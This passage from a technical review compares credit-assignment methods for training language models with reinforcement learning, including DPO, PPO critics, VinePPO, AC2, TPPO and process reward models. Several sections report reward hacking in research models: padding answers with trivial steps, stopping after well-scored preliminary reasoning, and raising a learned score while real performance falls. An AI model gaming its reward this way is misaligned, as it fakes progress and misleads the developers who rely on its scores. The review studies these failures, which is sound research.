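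*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found a much smaller gap with an 8-billion-parameter model. DPO scored 43.2 on ProcessBench, and a method that trains every intermediate score to predict the final one scored 44.9. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, though its size may explain part of that lead. DPO was weak mainly on hard problems. Its score fell from 72.1 on school mathematics to 26.7 on the hardest set, while the larger model's fell from 87.3 to 71.1.

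A different measurement by Nikulkov favours DPO. Given only the first half of each of two responses, the DPO-trained models picked the better response 74–80% of the time, compared with 48–60% for ordinary reward models, which are trained to score only complete responses. So the implicit rewards carry information before the response ends. However, picking the better response is easier than finding a mistake, since one response may be better written from its first sentence. On complete responses, the ordinary reward models were more accurate, at 84–94% compared with 78–84% for the DPO-trained models.

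*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason for the weaker performance. Implicit reward models were found to rely more on superficial features of the tokens than reward models with a dedicated scoring output do, even when both are trained on the same data with the same loss. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a school mathematics problem, in which DPO gave large rewards to line breaks but not to the dollar amounts that determined the answer.

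To test whether the scores are useful for reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three kinds of reward. Their own token-level scorer learns from the same preference pairs but is separate from the model that generates text. The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Reward | Trained with PPO | Trained with REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
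| One score for the whole response | 46.7% | 48.6% |
| DPO's token scores | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Separate token-level scorer | 52.6% | 53.3% |

Token-level credit helped here when it came from a better scorer. DPO's scores worked slightly better than a single score with one algorithm and slightly worse with the other.

The scores also change during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that the highest-scoring tokens early and late in a DPO run overlapped by only 56%. It used the current scores to give some tokens more weight in the loss, updating the weights throughout training. An 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test, rose from 40.8% with ordinary DPO to 50.6%. Weights fixed early in training gave 41.2%. But the model's average rating on MT-Bench, a chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10, so it is unclear how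 much the extra weighting improves responses overall.

### Why preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls. The loss can still go down because it depends only on how probable the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 50% to the preferred response, 40% to the rejected one and 10% to a third that isn't in the data. If training changes these to 40%, 4% and 56%, the loss goes down because the ratio of preferred to rejected rises from 1.25 to 10, even though the third response now has most of the probability.

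Rafailov and colleagues explain why a fall should be common. Average the implicit reward over the responses that the reference model would write:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative as soon as the model changes. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses are typical of its output. Their average log-probability must then fall as the model moves away from the reference. The argument is exact only if fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of preferred responses perfectly, and it doesn't imply that every preferred response becomes less likely. In the summary experiment, implicit rewards fell for both preferred and rejected responses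 when training followed preliminary fine-tuning. Without that stage, the average implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed positive.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that token probabilities generally fell, that a small share of them changed a great deal, and that the probability of the end-of-response token fell the most. A negative implicit reward is therefore weak evidence that a token did harm, and it has to be compared with the scores of other tokens or steps before it can serve as credit.

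### Several turns and an unpredictable environment

An agent's transcript contains text that the model didn't write, such as error messages and web pages. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Some earlier methods had treated the whole transcript as one response, which trains the model to make the tool's output more likely in successful attempts and less likely in failed ones. But the probability of the tool's output doesn't depend on which model is using the tool, so it cancels from DPO's ratio between the trained model and the reference. The loss should therefore exclude tool output, which stays in the model's input.

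A harder difficulty remains after that correction. For an attempt of $H$ turns, with $a_h$ now standing for everything the model writes in turn $h$, the reward at the optimum is

$$R = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)}}_{\text{DPO's score}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_1)}_{\text{same for both attempts}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

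The value of the first state acts as the normalising term, and it cancels because both attempts start from the same prompt. The last sum is the luck of the environment, meaning how much each reply raised or lowered the value relative to what was expected after the model's action. It differs between attempts, so it doesn't cancel. If a test server times out on one in five correct patches, a correct patch has a value of about 0.8 before the result comes back. A pass then raises the value by 0.2, and a time-out lowers it by 0.8. The DPO loss has no term for this luck, so it attributes it to the tokens the model wrote.

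In a single attempt, trajectory-level policy gradients also attribute the effects of luck to the model's choices, but these errors average out over many attempts. DPO's first update is also correct on average, but the policy it converges to is biased because the loss treats the reward as if it depended only on the model's choices. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the loss is valid only when the environment's replies are predictable. Otherwise, training would need a value network to estimate the effect of luck, and DPO was meant to make such a critic unnecessary.

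The condition was reasonable for these experiments because running code usually gives the same result each time. The training checked only final answers and generated new pairs as it went on. It raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy by 6.4 points on GSM8K, to 83.9%, and by 5.1 points on MATH, to 51.2%. A newer 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 2.2 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on MATH. These gains are over supervised fine-tuning, so they show that the comparisons helped but don't measure how well DPO divided the credit among turns.

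The normalising terms can fail to cancel even when the environment is fully predictable. This can happen when comparing the fifth turns of two attempts that have already diverged, because those turns start from states with different values. It can also happen when the penalty varies from token to token. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that each position then has its own normalising term, which depends on the text so far, so they describe their loss as an approximation.

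### Step-level pairs and implicit step rewards

Step-level preference methods restore the cancellation by making both responses start from the same partial solution. The trainer keeps the text up to some point and compares two possible next steps, so only those steps affect the loss. Someone still has to find out which step is better. Xiong and colleagues describe several ways of doing this in mathematics:

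- A strong model such as GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in a failed solution.
- A tree search estimates the chance of success after each candidate step.
- The model restarts a correct solution from the middle, with more randomness, until it produces a wrong one.

In the coin-flip example, a pair that differs in one flip and in its result identifies the decisive flip. But a trainer who changes one flip at a time needs about 50 tries on average to find it. The accurate credit in step-level DPO therefore comes from the person, model or search that builds the pairs. In the restart method, everything after the restart still receives the same credit.

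iStar takes the opposite approach and tries to extract step-level credit from comparisons between complete attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the agent. In each round the agent makes several attempts at a task, and a check of the results sorts them into better and worse. DPO trains $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of these attempts, with the agent's previous version $\pi_{\text{old}}$ as the reference. The implicit reward of the agent's action at turn $t$ is then

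$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid \text{history})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid \text{history})}$$

The trainer standardises these rewards across all the steps in the group, multiplies them by a constant, and adds them to the usual trajectory-level credit. Although the step rewards come from the same final results as that credit, they can still reduce noise because $\pi_\phi$ combines information from many attempts, as a critic does. Zhang considers the lack of an explicit reward model or critic to be iStar's main advantage, but the second language model performs much of the same function and also takes compute to train.

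Liu and colleagues tested iStar with 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes can't be undone. Adding iStar to RLOO raised the average success rate over three runs from 77.4% to 86.5% on WebShop and from 86.3% to 91.7% on VisualSokoban. They also compared ways of using the step rewards, with one run of each.

| Credit used with RLOO | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
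|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step penalties supplied by the puzzle | – | 87.5% |
| Implicit rewards added to the final reward | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Implicit rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| Implicit rewards for each step (iStar) | 89.1% | 93.0% |

Scoring whole steps worked better than scoring tokens, which fits the evidence that DPO's individual token scores are unreliable. But each version was run only once, and iStar's WebShop results varied by nearly three points across three runs, so the exact differences mean little.

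The gains were smaller in SOTOPIA, where the agent tries to reach a social goal by talking with another model. On the hard scenarios, its score rose from 7.92 to 8.06 out of 10 when it talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these as gains of 14% and 48%, but the scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The other speaker's replies are unpredictable, so the missing luck term should matter here, but they don't address it in their theoretical argument.

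iStar's results suggest that DPO can learn usable credit for whole steps, at least with fresh attempts in every round and the final result still in the update. Ordinary DPO has neither safeguard. It hides the credit-assignment problem inside a loss that looks like supervised learning, and whether the model ends up crediting the right steps depends on which responses the trainer happened to pair.

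## Estimating the value of intermediate states

In DPO, the choice of pairs determines how credit is divided. A more direct approach is to estimate the value of each intermediate state and credit each action with the change in value, as in the program-repair example. But poor estimates can make training worse than giving every token the same credit.

### PPO's critic

PPO's critic, which predicts the final reward from each partial response, usually starts as a copy of a language model, with an output layer that produces one number instead of probabilities for the next token. After each batch of attempts, the trainer adjusts the critic's parameters $\phi$ to reduce the squared error of its predictions:

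$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R(\tau)\big)^2\Big]$$

The critic is trained with the same target for every partial response in an attempt, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The ideal predictions still differ between partial responses. If 80% of the attempts that pass through a partial response succeed, the prediction with the lowest squared error there is 0.8. But a long partial response almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar text instead of averaging over repeated visits.

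### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO turns the critic's predictions into credit with a formula called generalised advantage estimation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed it while training simulated robots to run. The formula starts from the change in the critic's prediction at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

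At the last step, this is the final reward minus the last prediction. The credit for an action is its own change plus all the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the action's own change counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves $R(\tau) - V(s_t)$. The table applies the formula to the program repair, assuming an exact critic.

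| Run | Action | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Open the right file | +0.3 | +0.35 | +0.5 |
| Successful | Redundant search | 0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Successful | Correct patch | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Failed | Open the right file | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Failed | Bad patch | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

With an exact critic, $\lambda = 0$ gives the true advantages. At $\lambda = 1$, the first action gets the same credit as it would from comparing the return with an average, as GRPO does, and later actions still get credit for events that come after them. In the coin-flip example, every flip after the decisive one would get zero credit at $\lambda = 1$, because the critic's estimate already matches the result, but every flip before it would still get random credit. If the decisive flip is equally likely to be anywhere, the critic removes about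 half of the random credit.

Setting $\lambda = 1$ is the safe choice when the critic is inaccurate. At this setting, the critic's prediction serves only as a baseline, so the update is right on average whatever the critic predicts. Any lower setting biases the update if the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more attempts reduce noise, but bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited attempts.

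With the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of the final reward is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 positions before the end, and about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 positions before the end. In a response of several thousand tokens, nearly all the credit therefore depends on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

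In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With standard PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell. PPO reached 5.6% on AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

The first fault came from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, as developers often do. The reward model has learned to score only complete responses, and it gives lower scores to less complete text. The critic's predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, even if the model's chance of success hasn't changed. Generalised advantage estimation treats each rise as the result of a good action, and the earliest tokens receive the most false credit. Yuan and colleagues argue that this pushed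 the model towards short responses.

Their remedy was to train the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic on the final rewards. This stage worked best when it lasted 100 steps. After 100 more steps of ordinary training, the model scored 30.1%, compared with 20.6% when the first stage lasted 50 steps and 25.1% when it lasted 150.

The second fault was in the critic's targets, which PPO normally builds with the same $\lambda$ it uses to assign credit to the policy. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for an early token contains almost none of the final reward and consists mostly of the critic's later predictions, so errors can persist. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the policy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, also reject one-step targets when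 the reward model scores only the complete response.

With both repairs, which they call VC-PPO, the model scored 41.9% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000, it scored 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while training the critic with $\lambda = 1$ throughout:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
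| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.0 | 29.4% |

At $\lambda = 1$, the critic was only a baseline, and accuracy was below GRPO's 35.8%. At $\lambda = 0.95$, most tokens got their credit almost entirely from the critic, and accuracy was 12 points higher than at $\lambda = 1$. A well-trained critic can therefore supply useful information about individual passages. Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek found that PPO did worse below $\lambda = 1$, possibly because they also used the lower value for the critic's targets, which would have damaged the critic as well as changing how the policy used it.

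Largely the same team went further in a second paper. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Each token's credit then depends mainly on roughly the next 5% of the response, whatever the response's length. The final reward has a weight of only about two billionths at the first token, so the formula relies heavily on the critic.

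VAPO scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for DAPO, the GRPO variant, and 5% for standard PPO. Three repeated runs scored 60–61%. Yue and colleagues then removed each of VAPO's seven changes in turn.

| Change removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Training the critic first | 11% |
| Separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 33% |
| $\lambda$ that depends on length | 45% |
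| Higher upper limit for clipping | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct attempts | 54% |
| Several attempts at each question | 55% |

The three changes to value estimation mattered most, but VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO probably overstates the critic's contribution. Without the extra imitation, which DAPO doesn't use, the lead falls to about four points.

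### Sampling continuations in place of a critic

A trainer can also measure values directly, by having the model finish a partial response many times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, used this to replace PPO's critic with sampling:

1. The model writes an attempt, and the trainer splits it into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks or punctuation.
2. From the start of each step, the current model writes nine fresh continuations. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that point.
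3. The change in value across a step becomes the credit for every token in it.
4. The trainer updates the model on the original attempt only. The extra continuations serve just to measure values.

The estimates are right on average but rough. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from nine continuations is typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two small open models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the GSM8K and MATH datasets. For each dataset, they first fine-tuned both models on its worked solutions, then trained them separately with each method, using 64 attempts per question and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The comparison methods were PPO, GRPO, RLOO, ReST-EM (repeated fine-tuning on successful attempts) and DPO+, a version of DPO that penalises any fall in the probability of the preferred response.

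VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets. Its lead was larger on MATH, where PPO scored 42.8% with the 7B model. VinePPO also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better. In a test with the 1.1B model, accuracy improved as the number of continuations rose from one to three to nine.

The continuations made each training step slower, by up to 5 times for the 1.1B model and 2 times for the 7B model. On MATH, VinePPO nevertheless passed PPO's best accuracy sooner:

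| Model | Reduction in training steps | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.8 times fewer | 1.51 times less |

The figures for the 7B model agree with the average step times that Kazemnejad and colleagues report. For the 1.1B model, those averages imply a saving of about 1.9 times, so the 3.0 figure is less certain.

To find out why PPO did worse, they compared its critic with much more accurate estimates from 256 continuations per step. The critic did well on one standard measure, with its predictions explaining 70–90% of the variation in value. But when they gave it five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to the chance rate for most of training. A critic can recognise easy problems and promising attempts without being able to compare two similar next steps, which credit assignment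 requires.

The critic's errors were also larger later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorisation for early steps because they resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. The sampled estimates became more accurate towards the end because the model's continuations became more predictable.

Most reasoning steps had little or no advantage. In one solution to a problem about a parabola, two steps that completed the square raised the estimated chance of success by 0.2 and 0.5, and the other six left it unchanged. In another problem, a wrong substitution lowered the estimate by 0.6.

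The VinePPO and PPO runs differed both in how they estimated values and in how they used them, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say the methods differ only in estimation. PPO worked best at $\lambda = 1$, so it used its critic only as a baseline, while VinePPO credits each step with the change in value over that step, as at $\lambda = 0$. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of accurate values and local credit.

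The limit of 64 attempts per question also excludes the extra continuations. An attempt with ten steps needs about 90 of them, together roughly as long as 50 complete attempts. That computation could have gone toward larger groups in GRPO, and the reported time savings are relative to PPO, not GRPO. The number of extra tokens rises steeply with response length. For a response of 10,000 tokens in 100 steps, nine continuations from each step would take about 4.5 million tokens.

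### One value for the whole response

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids token-level critics, which can be unreliable, by training a critic to predict only the chance of success from the prompt. Every token gets the same credit, the reward minus this prediction, $R - V(x)$. The method works like GRPO with a learned baseline, so it needs one attempt per prompt instead of a group.

They tested SPPO on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

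| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| PPO, token-level critic | 44.1% | 56.4% |
| RLOO | 46.2% | 57.0% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per prompt | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| SPPO | 48.1% | 58.1% |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.6% |

SPPO was only slightly more accurate than GRPO, but it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times faster. A small critic was enough for the larger model, which suggests that judging a problem's difficulty is much easier than judging a partial solution.

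Wang and colleagues write that SPPO effectively solves the credit-assignment problem for long reasoning. It avoids the errors of a token-level critic, but it still rewards every step in a successful attempt equally. They also state that its variance doesn't depend on response length. That is true of the credit, which is one number, but the update applies that number to every token's gradient. In the coin-flip example, SPPO would have the same noise as ordinary trajectory-level credit.

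Their criticism of PPO's critic is more persuasive. The critic's predictions separated correct from incorrect attempts only near the end, when the answer was almost visible. Giving the last tokens little credit is reasonable if the result is already settled, but the critic also misses the earlier steps that settled it, and this does the harm.

### Updating before the final reward

In September 2026, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, took the opposite approach and let the critic replace the final reward in many updates. Their method, Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2), gives credit to chunks of 10,000 tokens in attempts that can run to 50,000:

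1. The trainer takes a stored attempt and cuts it at a random point.
2. The current model writes 16 continuations from there.
3. If the critic is reliable enough on that problem, each continuation stops after 10,000 tokens and the critic estimates its eventual score. Otherwise, each one runs to the end and a judge scores it.
4. Every new token in a continuation gets its score minus the average of the 16.

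The critic is the same language model as the policy. Given the problem and a partial solution, it outputs a value estimate from 0 to 1. If the model solved the problem in an earlier attempt, the critic also receives that solution. Wen and colleagues found that this reduced the critic's error at all four points in training they checked.

AC2 uses the critic in place of a final reward only when three conditions hold:

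- The critic's average error over the last five training steps is below a set threshold.
- Its most recent error on this particular problem is below a stricter threshold.
- The model has solved this problem at least once.

A quarter of the problems that meet these conditions still run to the end, so the trainer can check that the critic remains accurate.

Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 Olympiad proof problems and tested it on the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench. GRPO's score peaked at 18.50%. AC2 passed that score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text, and peaked at 20.57%. The difference between the two peaks is small, about nine marks out of 420. A version of GRPO that also started from stored partial attempts scored well below AC2 for the same computation, so the starting points alone don't explain the gain.

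The team also tested changes to the method.

| Version of AC2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | Peaked at 20.57% |
| No checks on the critic after it qualifies | Peaked at 18.66% |
| Stored attempts replaced only every ten steps | Levelled off at about 17.90% |
| Only successful attempts in the store | 17.35% at step 60, 14.67% at step 110 |
| Chunks of 2,000 tokens | 16.62% at step 100, 13.57% at step 120 |

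The result for short chunks matters because finer credit is better in theory. A shorter chunk usually changes the chance of success by less, so the critic's errors are larger relative to that change. Wen and colleagues also tested the condition on individual problems in a simpler version of AC2. The score at step 40 was 15.33% with the condition and 13.10% without it.

At step 80, even a qualified critic's estimate for a single partial attempt was off by 0.21 on average. Averaging its estimates over the 16 continuations reduced the error to 0.065. The method also needs several passes over the same problems to learn where the critic is reliable, so it doesn't yet suit training in which each problem appears only once.

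In VC-PPO and VAPO, most tokens got nearly all their credit from the critic, so Wen and colleagues understate the role of earlier critics for language models when they describe them as baselines at most. AC2 adds the ability to update the model without finishing the attempt.

### Predicting changes in value

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) redesigned the critic around changes in value. They first tested whether PPO's critic correctly identified if a passage had raised or lowered the chance of success, as estimated from 128 continuations from each of nine points in a response. The critic was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than guessing.

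Their design uses Bayes' rule. If $p_t$ is the chance of success before action $a_t$, then for a pass-or-fail reward

$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1 - p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} + \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

In the program repair example, 80% of successful attempts open the right file first, but only 20% of failed attempts do. Opening it therefore multiplies the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%. TPPO's critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them to get the value. It trains on the same final results as PPO's critic and needs no extra attempts.

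The table below compares five methods trained on the same problems, with eight attempts per prompt. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Credit | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same for every token | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| SPPO | Same for every token | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| PPO | Differs by token | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | Differs by token | 32.0% | 37.6% |
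| TPPO | Differs by token | 41.6% | 45.9% |

TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points. On coding tasks with a 9-billion-parameter model, it beat PPO by an average of 7.0 points.

It is less clear that TPPO did better because it found the decisive steps. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and changed only the critic's design, the critic's accuracy in judging whether the value rose or fell increased only from 50.7% to 52.7%. At $\lambda = 1$, credit depends on the level of the predicted value, not on each small change, and TPPO also estimated that level more accurately than PPO. Much of the gain may therefore come from a better baseline. TPPO also kept its lead at $\lambda = 0.95$, and at $\lambda = 0$ with credit for whole segments, so its estimates of local changes probably helped too.

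### How much uniform credit wastes

Most reasoning steps in VinePPO's experiments had almost no effect on the result, yet trajectory-level credit pushes the model towards or away from all of them. This is the clearest sign that such credit is wasteful. With more accurate credit, the model learned more from the same number of training attempts. But giving tokens different credit isn't enough. In the TPPO comparison, PPO and VAPO did no better than GRPO and SPPO, so an inaccurate critic can do as badly as uniform credit. VAPO's lead over critic-free training also didn't appear in these smaller models, although a rival team's version of VAPO may not be as well tuned as the original.

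Whether uniform credit wastes computation depends on how much computation better estimates require. VinePPO's continuations are practical for responses of a few hundred tokens but quickly become impractical for longer ones. AC2 is more informative about long attempts because Wen and colleagues compared it with GRPO by the computation each used to generate text. AC2 passed GRPO's best score with a 2.5-fold saving in this computation. A factor of about 1.3 came from taking 90 training steps instead of 120, and a factor of about 1.9 came from generating less text per step. The second factor was larger because AC2, unlike GRPO, can assign credit before an attempt is finished.

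## Rewarding intermediate steps

A trainer can give each step or turn a *process reward* instead of training a critic. This reward can supplement the final reward or replace it. If step $t$ receives reward $r_t$, the usual policy gradient credits it with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n$. Steps in the same attempt can then get different credit, but the quality of that credit depends on the quality of the process rewards.

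### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to get feedback on intermediate steps is to ask people for it. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built a dataset called PRM800K by having annotators mark whether each step in a model's mathematical solutions was correct. A *process reward model* trained on such labels can score new steps automatically. According to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step produced significantly better reward models for mathematics than feedback on final answers alone. A better reward model helps with choosing among finished solutions, but it may still work poorly as a reward for training.

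Step labels can also come from sampled continuations, as in VinePPO. Each step's label is the share of continuations from the end of that step that reach the correct answer. A process reward model can learn to predict these labels, so the trainer doesn't have to sample continuations for every new attempt. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses only final answers to train a verifier that predicts from each partial solution whether the answer will be right, then looks for the first step where the verifier's confidence drops sharply.

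Such labels measure the chance of eventual success, so a wrong step can still get a good label if the model that writes the continuations often catches mistakes. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) objects that these estimates are unreliable when samples are few and depend on which model completes the solution.

*CAPO* uses a language model as a judge instead. An ordinary model reads the whole solution once and lists the wrong steps. To reduce errors, the trainer can collect several such lists and penalise only the steps that all of them, or at least half of them, include. Each token's reward then depends on both the final answer and the step it belongs to:

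| Final answer | Token in a sound step | Token in a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 |

Every token of a correct solution scores higher than any token of a wrong one, so the final answer still matters most. When Xie and colleagues made the penalty for wrong steps too large, responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. The model had learned to write long runs of simple, correct steps.

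A step can be correct without helping to solve the task. In the program repair, the redundant search contains no error, so a judge that scores correctness would rate it as highly as the patch. Zhang therefore treats process reward models and judges as proxies for causal credit unless they have been calibrated against actual continuations or interventions. This matters for most of the field, since 32 of the 42 methods in Zhang's full-text audit address tasks whose intermediate steps are hard to check.

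### When an added reward changes the best policy

Suppose the repair agent earns 1 for a working patch and 0.1 for each relevant file it reads. An agent that reads three files and fixes the bug earns 1.3. An agent that reads 20 files and never writes a patch earns 2, so this reward can favor reading files over fixing the bug.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of added reward that can't have this effect. *Potential-based shaping* assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and pays the agent for changes in it. Without discounting, the payments cancel over an attempt:

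$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, the added reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every attempt at the task, so it can't change which policy is best. Reading files could still add reward early on, but later steps would subtract the same amount by the end.

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal of training but does not guarantee that credit is divided well among steps. The shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so crediting a step with all of them is the same as subtracting $\Phi(s_t)$ as a baseline, as PPO does with its critic at $\lambda = 1$. Shaping gives each step its own local credit only if the trainer discounts or ignores later shaping rewards. A bad potential then biases the update, as a bad critic does.

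For step scores from sampled continuations, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage under *any* policy $\mu$ can serve as the step reward without changing the best policy. This is because the expected total reward for a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi) - J(\mu)$, and $J(\mu)$ does not depend on $\pi$. In shaping terms, the potential is $\mu$'s value.

The action value, which is the chance of success after the step, has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes these scores falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the maximum reward. In the program repair, the redundant search leaves the chance of success at 0.8. An agent rewarded with the advantage earns nothing for the search, but one rewarded with the action value earns 0.8 every time it repeats it. Labels from continuations estimate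 action values, so a trainer should reward the change from one label to the next rather than the label itself.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1*, which reported strong results from final answers alone, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
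- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but thought the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its own failed attempts don't rule out the approach.

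The third objection, which applies to any learned score, is that the model can raise the score without getting better at the task. When DeepSeek used a reward model that scored the helpfulness of responses, the reward rose during training while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Step scores may give the model more opportunities to do this, because it can collect them many times in one attempt.

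### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this hacking comes mainly from adding up step scores. When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they typically judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one mistake can ruin the answer. In training, however, they add the scores, so enough good steps can outweigh a fatal mistake. The possible total also grows with the number of steps.

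Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum instead. If $w$ is the worst step, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

The table applies both rules to a made-up solution, before subtracting any baseline.

| Step | Score | Return when scores are added | Return under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Plan the solution | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
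| Make an algebra mistake | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Continue from the wrong result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores encourages the opening steps of a failed solution much more than it discourages the mistake. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to write the preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to stop before solving the problem.

PURE assigns as much blame to the sound opening steps as to the mistake, as trajectory-level credit does in a failed attempt. Its stability therefore comes partly from dividing credit less finely. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation to the minimum score, weighting lower scores more heavily.

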